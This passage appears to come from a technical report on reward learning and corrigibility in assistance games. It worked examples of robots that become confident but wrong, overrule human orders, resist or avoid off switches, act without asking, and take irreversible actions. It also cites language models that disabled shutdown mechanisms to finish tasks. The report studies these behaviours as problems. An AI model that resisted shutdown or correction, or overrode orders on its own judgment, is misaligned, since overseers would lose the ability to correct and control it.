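It is hard to separate what someone enjoys now from what she expects to gain later. If a robot's owner keeps walking down a corridor to a storeroom, she may want to reach the storeroom, or she may enjoy each step down the corridor and dislike each step back. With suitable reward values, the two explanations predict exactly the same behavior. But if a renovation moves the storeroom, a robot that believes the first explanation will go to the new location, while one that believes the second will still walk down the old corridor.

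Watching the owner after the renovation would help distinguish the two. Cao and colleagues prove that observing someone act on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can determine that reward up to a constant. In practice, the environments should differ substantially, because otherwise small errors in estimating her behavior can produce large errors in the inferred reward. They also note that Amin and Singh had earlier shown, without assuming noisy choices, that observing someone in several well-chosen environments can determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and a constant.

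These results don't cover states that nobody can reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for worlds with continuous states and actions. The reward can be determined only up to changes like those from v, and it remains undetermined on events that never occur under the person's policy.

Another kind of ambiguity arises when the reward depends on how an action turns out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that behavior reveals only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. Suppose a person likes pressing a button that turns on a red or a green light with equal probability. The red light could be worth 2 and the green 0, or the other way round, or both could be worth 1. A robot in the same room doesn't need to know which, because pressing the button is worth 1 on average in every case.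 If the button in another room always turns on the red light, pressing it could be worth 2, 0 or 1.

The paper proves that such ambiguity can be severe. If an action's outcome probabilities change in the new environment, then for any average value you choose, some reward fits the original behavior perfectly and gives the action that value there. Evidence from one environment can therefore make a robot sure of what to do there but leave it unsure almost everywhere else.

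Asking people to compare short pieces of behavior can reveal more. If their choices follow the noisy choice model exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every transition possible in the environment. The pieces can start anywhere, so they can include situations that the person would never get into by herself. Comparisons of complete runs from the usual starting point can't reveal the rewards of transitions that no such run could reach.

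### Which doubts keep a robot careful

A robot that is permanently unsure of the reward is not necessarily cautious. In the environment where the robot watched the owner, the terms containing v add up to v(s₀) for every plan, where s₀ is the starting state. The remaining rewards therefore assign different values to each plan but rank the plans in the same order. A robot that maximizes the average over these rewards can ignore the differences in value, but a worst-case planner can ignore them only if it measures every reward against a suitable reference point.

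Lava is different because some of the remaining rewards favor driving across it and others don't, and the robot can't learn which are right in Alice's lava-free training environment. Suppose crossing lava has the same payoffs as taking the shortcut, and the robot starts with a 0.1 probability that lava is harmful, independent of everything else it could learn there. After a thousand days without lava, the probability is still 0.1. A CVaR robot with α = 0.1 avoids lava as carefully as on the first day, and an averaging robot is just as willing to cross it.

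Waiting is useful to a robot only if it can learn about lava in the meantime. If it can only watch people on grass and dirt, it will never learn the lava weight, so it stays uncertain but has no reason to keep its options open. If it can ask Alice about lava, asking is as valuable after a thousand days as it was at the start.

### Is it a mistake for caution to fade?

If the model is correct, the robot is right to become less careful. A robot that already knew whether the vase mattered would earn 2(1 − p) per errand on average, while one that always cuts through earns 2 − 10p. The difference, 8p, falls from 0.89 after three observations to 0.12 after six and 0.008 after ten, and it is zero if the robot is certain and correct. A robot that always goes round earns 2(1 − p) less than the one that knows, and this loss approaches 2 as the evidence accumulates.

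The robot can still be unlucky before it reaches certainty. Even if the owner values the vase, there is a 1 in 64 chance that her careless days will at some point outnumber her careful days by six. But a correct model accounts for such runs. Of all the vases for which the robot reaches p = 1/65, one in 65 is valuable, and cutting through still earns 1.85 on average.

A designer could make caution fade more slowly by making the robot less confident than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy signal of a customer's preferences and overestimates the noise. This strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but lowered the average value it produced, which was highest when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

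The vase example has the same trade-off. If the averaging robot counts every two careless days as one, it starts taking the shortcut after the fifth day instead of the third. With one errand per day, this gives up about 2.3 in expected reward on the third and fourth days. The delay would be worth that loss only if the robot's model of its owner could be wrong.

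## When the agent is confident but wrong

A robot with a misspecified model can become just as confident as one with a correct model. A model is misspecified if it assigns zero probability to the truth or is wrong about how the evidence is produced. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard models of human behavior are misspecified in most applications.

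### Becoming sure of a falsehood

The robot that watches how its owner handles the vase expects her to be careless on two days in three if the vase is junk and on one day in three if she values it. Suppose she values it but has small children and is careless on six days in ten. Over ten such days, six careless and four careful, the robot's odds that she values the vase fall to a quarter of their starting value.

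| Days | p | What the robot expects from cutting through | What cutting through is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −3.00 | −8 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.00 | −8 |
| 30 | 0.015 | 1.85 | −8 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 1.99 | −8 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 2.00 | −8 |

The robot's belief moves toward whichever candidate better predicts how often she is careless, and 60% is closer to two-thirds than to one-third. If she were careless on fewer than half of the days, the robot would still learn the truth, but more slowly. Risk aversion doesn't help for long. A robot that averages is ready to break the vase after about 10 days, and one that uses CVaR with α = 0.1 is ready after about 28.

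The robot can't detect its mistake from the posterior alone. It could compare its predictions with what it sees, but if the vase were junk, it would expect about 67 careless days in 100, give or take 5, so seeing 60 would not be alarming. After 1,000 days, the gap between 600 and the expected 667 would be hard to explain by chance, but the vase would already be gone.

Counting one piece of evidence several times has the same effect. Suppose the owner is moving house and is careless with everything for six days. A robot that treats these as six independent observations lowers p from 0.5 to 0.015 and calculates an expected value of 1.85 for the shortcut. If the six days amount to one observation, p should be 1/3 and the expected value is −1.3. An ensemble of reward models becomes overconfident in much the same way when the models share errors.

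The true reward may also be missing from the robot's list. Suppose the vase is junk, but the owner's baby crawls under the shelf, so broken glass there would make the shortcut worth −50. The robot considers only the values 2 and −8, so when it correctly learns that the vase is junk, it becomes sure the shortcut is worth 2. When Mindermann and colleagues wrongly limited their program to linear rewards, it likewise ended up with low uncertainty and high regret.

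Every candidate reward function may be wrong. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes being unsure which utility function a person has from being unsure whether she has one. It adds that a reward inferred from behavior in one environment may stop applying once the AI changes that environment.

### Orders as evidence

A person who sees the robot heading for the shelf can tell it to go round. Suppose the robot has reached p = 0.000001 and believes that its owner chooses with β = 1. Each order then multiplies the odds that she values the vase by about 8.4, the same factor as when the robot watched her take the detour. The robot ignores five orders and obeys the sixth. If it believes that β is 0.1, it ignores 29 orders before obeying. If its candidates never included one in which she values the vase, no number of orders will make it obey.

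*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied this kind of disobedience in simulation. At each step, a human orders one of 10 actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The reward is a weighted sum of 10 features, and the robot must infer the weights from the orders. The human makes mistakes, with β = 0.5 in this report's notation.

If a robot's model is correct, it does at least as well on average by acting on its posterior mean as by always obeying, and better if the human makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling her, though it also learns more slowly from her noisier orders. In the long run, it follows her orders only when they are best.

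These results changed when the robot's list of features was wrong. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. An order that depends on a missing feature looks like a mistake to the robot. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but still eventually reached the maximum gain. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

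A wrong value of β did no harm to a robot that ignored its prior and used the weights that best explained the orders. Misjudging β multiplies all of those weights by the same number, which doesn't change the robot's choices. The error does affect a robot that uses its prior, because β determines how quickly the orders outweigh the prior.

A robot that ignores the prior can also test for missing features. After a single order, its estimate should agree with the order unless no weights could make the ordered action best. For example, if three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no weights make the middle one better than both others. In the experiment, the robot obeyed the first ten orders regardless and counted how often the estimate from each order alone agreed with that order. If agreement was too rare, it kept obeying. The check improved results when features were missing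 and did no harm when none were.

### An error in the code

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that such results depend on the robot's programmers having made no serious errors. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original assistance game.) In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action earns 2 − 52θ and the other always earns 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the code makes the robot calculate the first action's reward as 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot takes that action whatever it believes about θ and whatever the human orders. If θ is 1, this loses 50.

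That happens 5% of the time and lowers the average reward by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human expects to lose by using the robot. In the shelf example, the same error would change the weight on a lost vase from −10 to +10, so a robot that was more certain its owner valued the vase would have a stronger incentive to break it.

Carey then tried several ways of adding an off switch.

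| Change to the game | What the faulty robot does | Best average reward for the human |
|---|---|---|
| An off switch that the robot can ignore | Ignores it | Negative |
| Hard-coded shutdown | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded shutdown, but the robot can avoid the place where it applies | Avoids that place | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
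| As above, with a reward equal to what it expects from carrying on | Shuts down if avoiding the switch has a small cost, but avoids it if that brings a small gain | Positive or negative |

The earlier theorems assume that the robot has the correct posterior, so they don't apply to these games. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it should depend on a small module that programmers can verify rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right.

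The test for missing features has a similar weakness. Suppose the robot's software treats two actions as one and always performs the worse of them. The robot predicts the human's orders perfectly, so it passes the test and then performs the worse action indefinitely, which means it never shuts down if shutting down was the better action.

Carey chose the numbers so that the error would cause a large loss, so the games show that this failure is possible but not how common it would be. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* responds that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, but grants that some are more fragile than others. Deference that comes from uncertainty is fairly fragile because it needs many parts of the system to work, whereas a hard-coded switch needs only a few. But as the table shows, even a hard-coded switch fails if the robot has a way around it.

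### Private information

An AI may also decline to defer when its model is correct and the human is rational, because it knows something she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives the example of an assistant that obtains code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

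| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best strategy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff rises to 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, for an average of 2. Partial communication, however, can lead the assistant to defer less than it would with no communication.

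The assistant's advantage depends on reading the code correctly. Running legacy code without asking gains 1.5 compared with asking, but running modern code that it has mistaken for legacy code loses 2.5. Acting alone is therefore better than asking only if the assistant is right more than 62.5% of the time when it identifies code as legacy. An assistant that overestimates its accuracy can act alone when asking would be better.

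*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an agent in an assistance game shuts down whenever an attentive human would want it to. One is that the agent knows what the human has observed, and another is that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed. Under these conditions, the agent can work out for itself that it should shut down, so the guarantee again relies on the agent's model being right.

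### Fully updated deference

Carey's robot ignores its owner because of a bug. The argument from fully updated deference is that an agent without bugs would also stop deferring, and might resist shutdown well before it had finished learning. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about it between Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell, a leading advocate of assistance games. The argument has five premises:

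1. The agent lets people correct it only because they know more than it does about its goal.
2. It can learn what they know by watching and questioning them, without letting them switch it off.
3. Once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, it acts on the mean of the rewards it still considers possible.
4. It can foresee this, so it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.
5. The mean reward it ends up with will be far from what people want.

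If all five are true, the agent resists correction when people most need to correct it. This can happen while the agent still has doubts. Yudkowsky says it stops exploring once it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve them.

Suppose an agent thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. The right product is worth 10 and the others are worth 0, so guessing is worth 3.3 on average. If people switch the agent off and do the job themselves, the result is worth 6, because they know what they want but do the job less well. An agent with only these two options lets people switch it off. But if the agent can stay on, find out what they want in 20 steps and then make it, the result is worth 8.2 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The agent then prefers to be switched off only if finding out would take more than about 50 steps.

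If people want one of the three products, they too are better off leaving the agent on. If they want none of them, the agent still calculates 8.2 and resists being switched off.

Russell disputes the premise that the agent will end up far from what people want. That would require a prior that gives the true reward no probability, which he says should never happen. Even if the prior left out the true reward, it might include one so similar that maximizing it would give people 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky replies that every learning rule anyone can currently state would leave the agent far from human values. To illustrate the difficulty, the article describes how its writer had spent the day writing and deleting text while cursing at the keyboard, and asks whether this reveals a preference for doing so.

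Russell also questions whether the agent can keep learning without deferring. Continuing to observe is an action that people might object to, for example if the agent is blocking a railway line. Unless observing is certain to be harmless, the agent has a reason to let people decide that too. This argument helps if the agent thinks people might have a good reason to stop it, but in the paperclip example it thinks they would be making a mistake.

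A related reply is that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. If the true reward is among the agent's candidates and shutdown is worse under all of them, shutdown really is worse and the agent is right to resist. If the true reward is missing, the prior is at fault. On this view, the remaining problems are to write a good prior and to keep the agent's beliefs accurate when developers have more incentive to make it capable than to do this.

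This reply correctly identifies the source of the error, but it gives up much of the appeal of deference. People wanted to be able to switch off an agent that had learned the wrong reward, and they can't if the agent defers only when it has learned the right one. Yudkowsky adds that a perfect learning rule would produce an agent that does what people want, but that the agent still wouldn't let them change the rule.

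Another response is that an agent can have reasons to defer other than uncertainty. People generally want to be able to correct their machines, and an agent could learn this preference like any other. Suppose the owner's reward subtracts 5 whenever the robot ignores a direct order. A robot that is certain of this, and certain that the vase is junk, still goes round the vase when she tells it to, because the shortcut adds only 2. The robot has to learn the size of the penalty correctly, though, and even then it would ignore the order if the shortcut added 6.

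Someone could also accept that a fully informed agent would resist shutdown, see no harm in that if it has the right reward, and still doubt the approach because it is hard to write down a prior that includes the true reward and a rule that correctly relates human behavior to rewards. This doubt seems the best founded, because the robot in the first example had the true reward on its list and went wrong only because of its rule.

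### Making caution last

A designer could prevent the robot from ruling anything out, for example by keeping p at 0.03 or above. A robot that can wait and learn would then always wait, and one that uses CVaR with α = 0.1 would always go round. If the vase is junk, waiting loses 0.2 on every errand and going round loses 2. A robot that simply averages would still cut through, because the shortcut is worth 1.7 at p = 0.03.

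A minimum probability also doesn't help with rewards that nobody listed. The robot could add new candidates when it sees something extremely unlikely under all its current ones, such as a one-in-a-billion event. This would help with an owner who keeps screaming at it to stop, but not with the careless parent, whose behavior was never surprising enough.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that robots should allow for incomplete preferences, where a person considers neither of two options better but doesn't consider them equal. They prove that someone who has to choose between two such options can look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently on different days. Suppose an owner always judges the vase correctly, but her answers to other questions convince the robot that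 she is right only 75% of the time. The robot then stops deferring to her about the vase once p falls below 0.077, even though it should always defer to her about it.

Letting people answer "I can't compare these" avoids this mistake, but the robot will then sometimes have no best option and must ask more questions or choose arbitrarily.

Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no task reward can outweigh them. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt usually takes precedence.

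The preference behind this rule depends on context, since the human wants the robot off if she says so and on otherwise. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to learn from preference data. Absolute priority is also a problem if it covers small risks, because the robot should then give up any amount of useful work to make a missed shutdown order slightly less likely.

Another idea is to have the robot assume that people's preferences change, so that it never finishes learning. If it thinks its owner's attitude to the vase has a 3% chance of reversing overnight, p is at least 0.03 every morning. One might expect this robot to avoid irreversible actions.

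In the master's thesis *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, Mayer (2024) simulated a robot in small worlds with two or four locations, where it could permanently remove routes between locations. When the human acted randomly or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often. It rarely took any when the human acted optimally.

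This may be because a robot gains little from keeping a route open if it can't tell where the goal is, or if the goal will have moved again by the time it finds out. The worlds were tiny, so the result may not carry over to larger ones, but it shows that changing preferences don't guarantee caution. They could also create a new problem, because a robot whose success depends on the preferences people end up with may gain by making them care less about vases.

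A fixed penalty of 3 for breaking the vase is a simple safeguard that stops even the robot that wrongly reached p = 0.000001. But if the vase is junk, the robot loses 2 on every errand. The penalty also has to exceed the largest gain that a faulty reward could assign to breaking the vase. With the sign error, breaking a valued vase appears to be worth 12, so a penalty of 3 would not be enough.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate rewards for keeping the off switch working and for keeping actions reversible. It proves that, in a single-step game, an assistant with these rewards waits for the human even when acting alone would maximize the expected task reward. In the file-deletion example, always waiting lowers the average reward from 1.75 to 1. The paper also shows that an agent can accept human control without benefiting people, or the reverse.

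*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the goal itself. The agent gets a way to reject updates to its goal without penalty. It predicts how well each action would score under its original goal if it rejected updates, then takes the best-scoring action without actually rejecting them. It therefore gains nothing by preventing an update, however confident it is. The method relies on the agent choosing each action for its predicted value alone, without planning how to raise later predictions. The agent also keeps acting on its original goal until an update arrives, so a robot that is wrongly sure the vase is junk will still break it if nobody intervenes in time.
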